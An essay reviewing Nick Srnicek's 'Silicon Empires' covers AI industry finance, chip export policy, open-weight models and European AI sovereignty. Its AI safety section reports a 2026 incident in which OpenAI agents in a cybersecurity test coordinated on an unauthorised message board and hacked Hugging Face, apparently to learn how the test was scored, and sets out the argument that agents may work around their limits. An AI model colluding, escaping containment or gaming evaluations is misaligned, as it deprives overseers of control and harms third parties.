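Google benefits from working in every layer of AI, from chips to consumer products. It has been making its own AI chips, called TPUs, for about a decade, and by some estimates it has more computing power than any other company. It trains its Gemini models on these chips in its own data centres, then uses the models in its search engine and other products. It can therefore adjust each part to fit the others, which makes its models fast and cheap to run.

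When Srnicek gave the interview, Anthropic was running its models on Google's TPUs and on chips from Amazon and Nvidia. He said this had kept the company from tailoring its models to one kind of hardware, and that a shortage of computing power was forcing it to limit how much customers could use them. Having several suppliers may also give Anthropic some bargaining power, since it can play them off against each other.

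### AI companies are not yet platforms

Srnicek jokes that *Silicon Empires* is "platform capitalism 2.0" with no platforms and much less capitalism. AI developers do not yet connect different groups of users as Uber connects riders and drivers. Their products also have no strong network effects, so customers move when another company releases a better model. Developers are trying to change this, but he did not think they had succeeded.

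The role of data has also changed. Social media companies collected personal data to target advertising. AI developers first trained their models on whatever they could copy from the internet. Since they all now have that material, it gives none of them an advantage. Srnicek attributes much of the recent progress to a later stage of training that uses specialist data, so far mostly from programming and mathematics. He expects biology, health and finance to be next, and says developers are now competing for private collections of data in such fields.

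### Does AI entrench Big Tech or disrupt it?

Srnicek thinks a common defense of the big technology companies is plainly wrong about AI. Their defenders often argue that regulators need not worry about their size, because the next major technology will bring them down as earlier ones did their predecessors. But competing in AI takes data, computing power and money, which these companies already have.

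His best example is again Google, which built AI into search and became one of the leading developers, even though many people had expected chatbots to replace its search engine and destroy its main source of income. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that selling cloud services is the quickest way to profit from AI, so the companies that own the clouds can afford short-term losses and are best placed to gain in the long run.

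The case for disruption has become stronger since the book came out. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current rate of sales projected over a year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February 2026. By comparison, Amazon Web Services took nine years from its launch to reach nearly $8 billion. Srnicek counts only three companies at the frontier, Google and the newcomers OpenAI and Anthropic.

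His remarks on data also weaken his argument. If every developer has the contents of the internet, and the most useful new data belong to hospitals, banks and software firms, then Big Tech's stores of personal data matter less than they did. Computing power and money would then be the main barriers to newcomers.

The way Anthropic pays for computing power illustrates these barriers. Under the arrangement Epoch AI describes, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the TPU systems and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the loans. Because Anthropic has no long record of steady income, the chip company Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if the payments stop. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, while investors wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid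 last.

Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, which Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf. Google has promised support if Fluidstack fails to pay. Google also supplies Anthropic's chips, even though the two companies' models compete.

This is strong evidence for Srnicek's view that the newcomers depend on Big Tech, but the dependence is partly mutual. Broadcom could lose up to $29 billion if Anthropic fails. Some investors were also willing to lend without a guarantee. So far, AI has produced new giants without displacing the old ones. Srnicek's thesis would be hard to defend if Anthropic or OpenAI could finance their chips and data centres on their own credit, and revenue growth on this scale makes that easier to imagine than it was in 2025.

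### Will companies build all the promised capacity?

In the 2026 interview, Srnicek doubted that companies, particularly OpenAI, would build all the computing capacity they had announced. He did not rule out a bubble, but in *Silicon Empires* he argues that a slump in AI would probably be short, because the technology has too much potential for the big companies to give up their lead. Wray thinks the book pays too little attention to the companies that are supposed to buy AI. He cites the economist Michael Roberts, who argues that many firms have survived since 2008 only on cheap credit and cannot afford to invest heavily in AI.

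According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers are planning infrastructure that will cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits and possibly more than they could raise by themselves.

Lenders have been willing to finance AI companies' growth. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, since Anthropic's backers had raised nearly $50 billion for a plan announced when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. This shows that one fast-growing company with strong guarantors could get funding, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI could.

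Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh emphasises in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that the boom requires power supplies and cooling systems as well as chips, so raising the money is only part of the task. Morgan Bazilian observes in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (2026) that the financing has spread from venture capital into the credit markets, although nobody yet knows whether customers will use all the capacity, it will earn enough cash, or all the sites will get electricity.

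Lenders are charging for some of these risks. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites meant for Anthropic, the $3.2 billion of debt carries 7.75 per cent interest even though Google supports the lease. Epoch AI takes the rate as a sign that investors still see significant risks, probably including construction delays and the limits on Google's support. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone still hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment for AI developers through 2028. Their first deal covered little more than one gigawatt. Srnicek's doubt is easier to justify for plans on that scale than for sites that are already financed.

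A crash could also settle the argument about entrenchment. In *Platform Capitalism*, Srnicek described how the dot-com bust of 2000 wiped out many internet companies and left the survivors in control. Big Tech could probably outlast a similar bust on income from its other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to persuade nervous lenders to fund them. But young companies can survive a crash too, as Google did after starting its AdWords advertising business seven months after the market peaked in 2000.

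## States, AI risk and what Srnicek wants done

AI companies need help from governments as well as lenders. Data centres take large amounts of land, water, minerals and electricity, and a friendly government can secure supplies, grant tax breaks and overrule local opposition. The second half of *Silicon Empires* is therefore about states. Srnicek describes a shift from globalisation under one dominant power to a fragmented, multipolar world. He also writes a free newsletter called *Silicon Empires* on AI, geopolitics and capitalism.

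### The end of the Silicon Valley consensus

Srnicek uses the term "Silicon Valley consensus" for an understanding between American politicians and technology companies. Both wanted goods and data to cross borders freely. The US government regulated the companies lightly, kept foreign markets open to them and resisted foreign taxes and rules on them. The companies kept their costs down with supply chains that ran through China.

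In the Jacobin review that mundo1phone reposted, Ben Wray writes that China's rise ended this arrangement, as Chinese companies became serious competitors and changed Silicon Valley's calculations. The American government began to put technological dominance ahead of open trade during Donald Trump's first term, and Joe Biden then tightened the restrictions on semiconductors.

According to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs*, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of AI at the start of 2024, but all four had reversed their position within a year. Military contracts are large and last for years, which suits companies with enormous costs. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

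The Argument describes a different explanation for the industry's move to the right, popular among American liberals, that the Biden administration drove technology executives away by expanding antitrust enforcement and clashing with Silicon Valley's political culture. The two explanations are compatible, since an executive can resent a government's antitrust policy and still want its military contracts.

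### The new tech right and the chip reversals

Srnicek sees a split in the industry between Big Tech, which sells all over the world and still mostly wants open markets, and a "new tech right" of defence and AI start-ups. Toni Čerkez notes in *AI interregnum* that the new tech right ranges from libertarians who dream of founding their own states to people with openly eugenicist views, united by hostility to "woke" politics. These start-ups are smaller than Big Tech, so they gain more from a government contract and care less about free trade. One of them, the weapons maker Anduril, displaced Microsoft in a $22 billion programme to supply the military with augmented reality equipment.

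Srnicek argues that American policy on selling chips to China keeps changing because two groups of technology companies want different things and neither has won. In his account, Nvidia and other companies that sell infrastructure want customers everywhere, while start-ups such as OpenAI rely on a nationalist vision of technology and want to limit foreign access. As Public Seminar recounts, the second Trump administration banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and then reversed the ban. It also ended a Biden-era policy of withholding the more advanced H200.

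Phenomenal World (2025) similarly describes the administration's new priority as exporting American chips, data storage and models as a package. It compares this policy with the imperialism that John A. Hobson described in the early twentieth century, when financiers looked abroad for places to invest.

Commercial interests explain less about how the export controls began. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with a former Biden adviser, credits them to a small White House team that understood how reliably AI improves with more computing power. Srnicek partly agrees, telling Extrapolate in an interview that beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task, also shape export controls. Officials who expect AI to improve suddenly have more reason to withhold chips.

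The two groups are also less divided than their labels suggest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the industry's biggest companies all promote the idea of a race with China, and use it to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Big Tech can therefore profit from confrontation too, as long as it does not lose too many customers.

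American policy tightened again in November 2026 with a new rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Srnicek could count this as a victory for the nationalists, but he could also have counted a looser rule as a victory for Nvidia. His account makes sense of each reversal afterwards, but he would need a way to measure which side is stronger to predict the next one.

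### China and the case for diffusion

China's leaders also left their internet companies largely alone at first. From late 2020 they imposed antitrust fines, refused mergers and blocked what would have been a record $34 billion share sale by the financial company Ant Group. They said they were controlling the "disorderly expansion of capital". They were hard on consumer services such as the ride-hailing company DiDi, and pressed technology companies to help develop industry.

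Srnicek argues that China now concentrates on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the wider economy, while American companies compete to build the best model. He attributes China's approach mainly to necessity, because it has less computing power and limited access to advanced chips.

Srnicek thinks China's approach may win in the long run, and relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that technologies such as electricity raise productivity only when many industries adopt them, which takes decades. The country that gains most is therefore the one that adopts them most widely, even if it did not invent them. Ding is disputing a common theory that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits.

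Ding himself was less optimistic about China. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), he argued that China was much better at producing innovations than at spreading them, and that observers therefore overrated its power. So Srnicek's conclusion requires both Ding's theory and evidence that Beijing has overcome this weakness in AI.

Some researchers see signs that it might. Hao Chen, in an interview with the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia about a paper written with Meg Rithmire, calls China's strategy "diffusion-forward" and argues that the American idea of a race obscures what the two countries are competing over. But the contrast between an American strategy of innovation and a Chinese one of diffusion is too simple, because the United States is also spreading AI through its economy. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*,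 the United States leads in software and AI agents, while China leads in physical AI. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth also suggests that customers are adopting American models quickly.

A more basic objection is that AI may not behave like electricity. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby sets out the case that a sufficiently capable model could write the code for its successor, which would build the next, until nobody could catch up with the leader. This has partly begun. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents did much worse at some kinds of work, so people are still essential. But a lead in AI already helps a company extend it, which was not true of electric generators.

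Computing power matters on either view, because a country needs chips to run AI in its factories and offices as well as to train new models. A shortage could therefore also slow the spread of AI in China. Čerkez likewise thinks the outcome depends on how China copes with this constraint. Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst introduced in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review*, focuses on the role of computing power in the balance of power between the two countries.

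All three reviewers largely accept Srnicek's account of the break with free trade. Public Seminar's reviewer values it for explaining policies that look incoherent, and stresses that the alliance between companies and the state is fragile. Wray is more critical of the book's politics. Srnicek makes only two demands in it, that the United States and China should not go to war and that Big Tech should not dominate AI, and Wray thinks the left will need a more ambitious programme.

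### AI safety

In the book's first chapter, Srnicek calls his analysis deflationary because it tries to avoid the exaggerations of both enthusiasts and doomsayers. It does not focus on AGI or threats to human existence, which he discussed more in his interview with The Blockchain Socialist. The episode is undated, but he mentioned Maine's data-centre law and Meta's monitoring of its staff as very recent news, which suggests he recorded it in late April 2026.

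The interviewer associated AI safety with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Srnicek said the social circle around AI safety had long put him off, on political and aesthetic grounds. He still doubts that a superhuman AI will take over the world, because he thinks such scenarios rest on unlikely assumptions about AGI.

Srnicek takes other dangers very seriously. He considers it entirely possible that AI will help people build cyberweapons that disable critical infrastructure, or biological weapons that kill large groups and perhaps threaten humanity. He wants international supervision of these risks rather than reliance on the good intentions of executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, though he admitted that such supervision seemed a long way off and did not describe how it would work.

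People who fear losing control of AI can reply that their argument needs few assumptions about AGI. An agent with almost any goal will do better if it has more access, information and computing power, and worse if someone stops it. It may therefore work around its limits even if nobody designed it to seek power.

This reply became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

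That aim falls far short of taking over the world, but the agents coordinated on a large scale to get past their limits even though they were not superhuman. The incident also makes it harder to maintain Srnicek's distinction between loss of control and cyberattacks, since a company's own agents carried out this attack during a test. International supervision would have to cover what happens inside AI companies as well as what outsiders do with finished products. Srnicek gave the interview about three months earlier and did not specify which assumptions about AGI he doubts.

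### A shared stock of open models

Srnicek does not think countries should have to choose between American and Chinese AI. American allies mostly use American systems, while Chinese companies promote cheaper ones in Africa and Asia. He fears this division encourages an arms race at a time when Germany is rearming and Japan has decided to export weapons.

The third option he proposes is for countries to build a shared stock of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. The stock would include the software that turns a model into a working agent. Companies from any country could contribute, including Mistral in France. This would also limit prices, because customers could switch to an open model if closed ones became too expensive. The limit would be fairly high, since running the best open models still takes a cluster of expensive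 chips.

He also wants AI systems to be interoperable, meaning that products from different companies work together. He gives students the example of British telephone networks, whose customers can call each other whichever company they use. An example in AI is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Anthropic handed it over to the Linux Foundation, which Srnicek welcomed, though he warned that later standards might be closed.

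Data portability, the right to take one's data to another provider, matters to him for a similar reason. An AI assistant builds a more detailed profile of its user than a social media company could, and uses it to shape advice on health, travel and much else. Without portability, users who changed assistants would lose that profile.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) recommends open systems for middle powers, arguing that only the United States and China can hope to control every layer of AI. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report explains that Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model because sovereignty means owning the adapted version.

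But Gemma comes from an American company, and many of the best open models are Chinese. Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, briefly led a ranking of open-weight models in April 2026. A country can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it depends on the developer for a better one. The shared stock would give countries real independence only if they also paid to develop new models for it.

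### Did open models fall behind in 2026?

Srnicek warned in the interview that open models might become scarcer during 2026 as other companies followed Meta in keeping their newest models closed. Alibaba, whose Qwen models had been the most popular open ones, had already done so. He thought open models were about six months behind closed ones and that the gap might widen.

He was right about Alibaba. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026) that the company had launched Qwen4-Max, whose parameters it did not publish. But Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month, and according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), that model led the open-weight models on an independent index in early December. Some large companies had pulled back from open release, but new open models were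 still appearing. The best of them remained some months behind the best closed models, with no clear sign that the gap had widened.

It may still widen, because the November export-control rule threatens Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely.

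### Open release and misuse

If open models do keep up, they make the dangers Srnicek fears more likely. A company can monitor a model it runs itself and cut off customers who misuse it, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Srnicek said it would be "wild" if everyone had Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, on their phone. He was also very worried about open models that could help create new viruses. He called for significant regulation but admitted he had no easy answer, as this is not his field of research.

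Developers can remove dangerous knowledge before release, though so far with limited success. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the previous model had scored only 33 per cent, so general progress had added far more ability than the precaution removed.

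Another possibility is to publish only models below some level of danger. Regulators often use a model's size as a rough guide to its danger, but a guest on AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* argues that smaller models can pose the greater security risk. Testing each model for dangerous abilities would be more reliable, but it would mean withholding some of the most capable models, so the shared ones would be a weaker alternative to American and Chinese products. Srnicek's proposal is easiest to defend for tools, standards and models that have passed such tests. For the most capable models, his wish to spread power conflicts with his wish to control weapons.

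### AI sovereignty for Europe

Srnicek gives three reasons why Europe should want AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to use, regulate and profit from AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Donald Trump or a later president could cut off access to American systems. European governments also have more power over European companies than over American ones. Finally, the profits would otherwise go to places such as Silicon Valley and Shenzhen.

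Srnicek thinks the European Union has become more willing to spend but lacks focus. It is funding huge computing centres and projects to apply AI in industry without having decided which layer of the technology matters most. He imagines Europe spending $200 billion on a model that leads every ranking, only for a better one to appear three months later. He also doubts the value of building models for particular European languages, since the next general model may handle all of them well.

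Others also think full independence is unrealistic. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies, finds several suppliers and insists on systems it can replace. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* prefers the term "AI agency" and expects countries to combine secure access to foreign systems with some capacity of their own. These approaches cover chips and energy, which a stock of open models does not provide.

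Srnicek suggests that sovereignty projects should contribute to the shared stock. This would help with the first of his reasons, because nobody could cut Europe off from models it already had. It would help less with the third, because American and Chinese companies could use the same free models and keep whatever they earned from them. To capture more of the profits, Europe would also have to sell products and services based on the models.

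### Bargaining over data centres

Srnicek considers a ban on AI politically impossible, because competing companies and countries would all have to agree to it. The companies have since moved somewhat closer to agreement. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and an agreement between the United States and China would be much harder to reach.

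Srnicek does not expect protesters to stop the construction of data centres either. If Maine refuses them, he said, the companies will build in Texas. He values the protests because they give local people bargaining power. Towns and regions used to offer tax breaks and cheap energy for the prestige of a billion-dollar investment. Now they can demand that a company keep electricity prices from rising, upgrade the grid and build renewable power. Data centres can also bring in substantial tax revenue if local governments stop granting tax breaks.

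This is a more generous view of local protest than he and Alex Williams took in *Inventing the Future*, although protest is still a means to another end. But a company that can avoid a ban by moving to Texas can avoid an expensive bargain the same way. Communities have most leverage where they control something scarce, such as a connection to the electricity grid, or where neighbouring regions agree on the same minimum terms. Their threat to refuse also has to be credible, so the campaigns for bans that Srnicek expects to fail may make the bargaining work.
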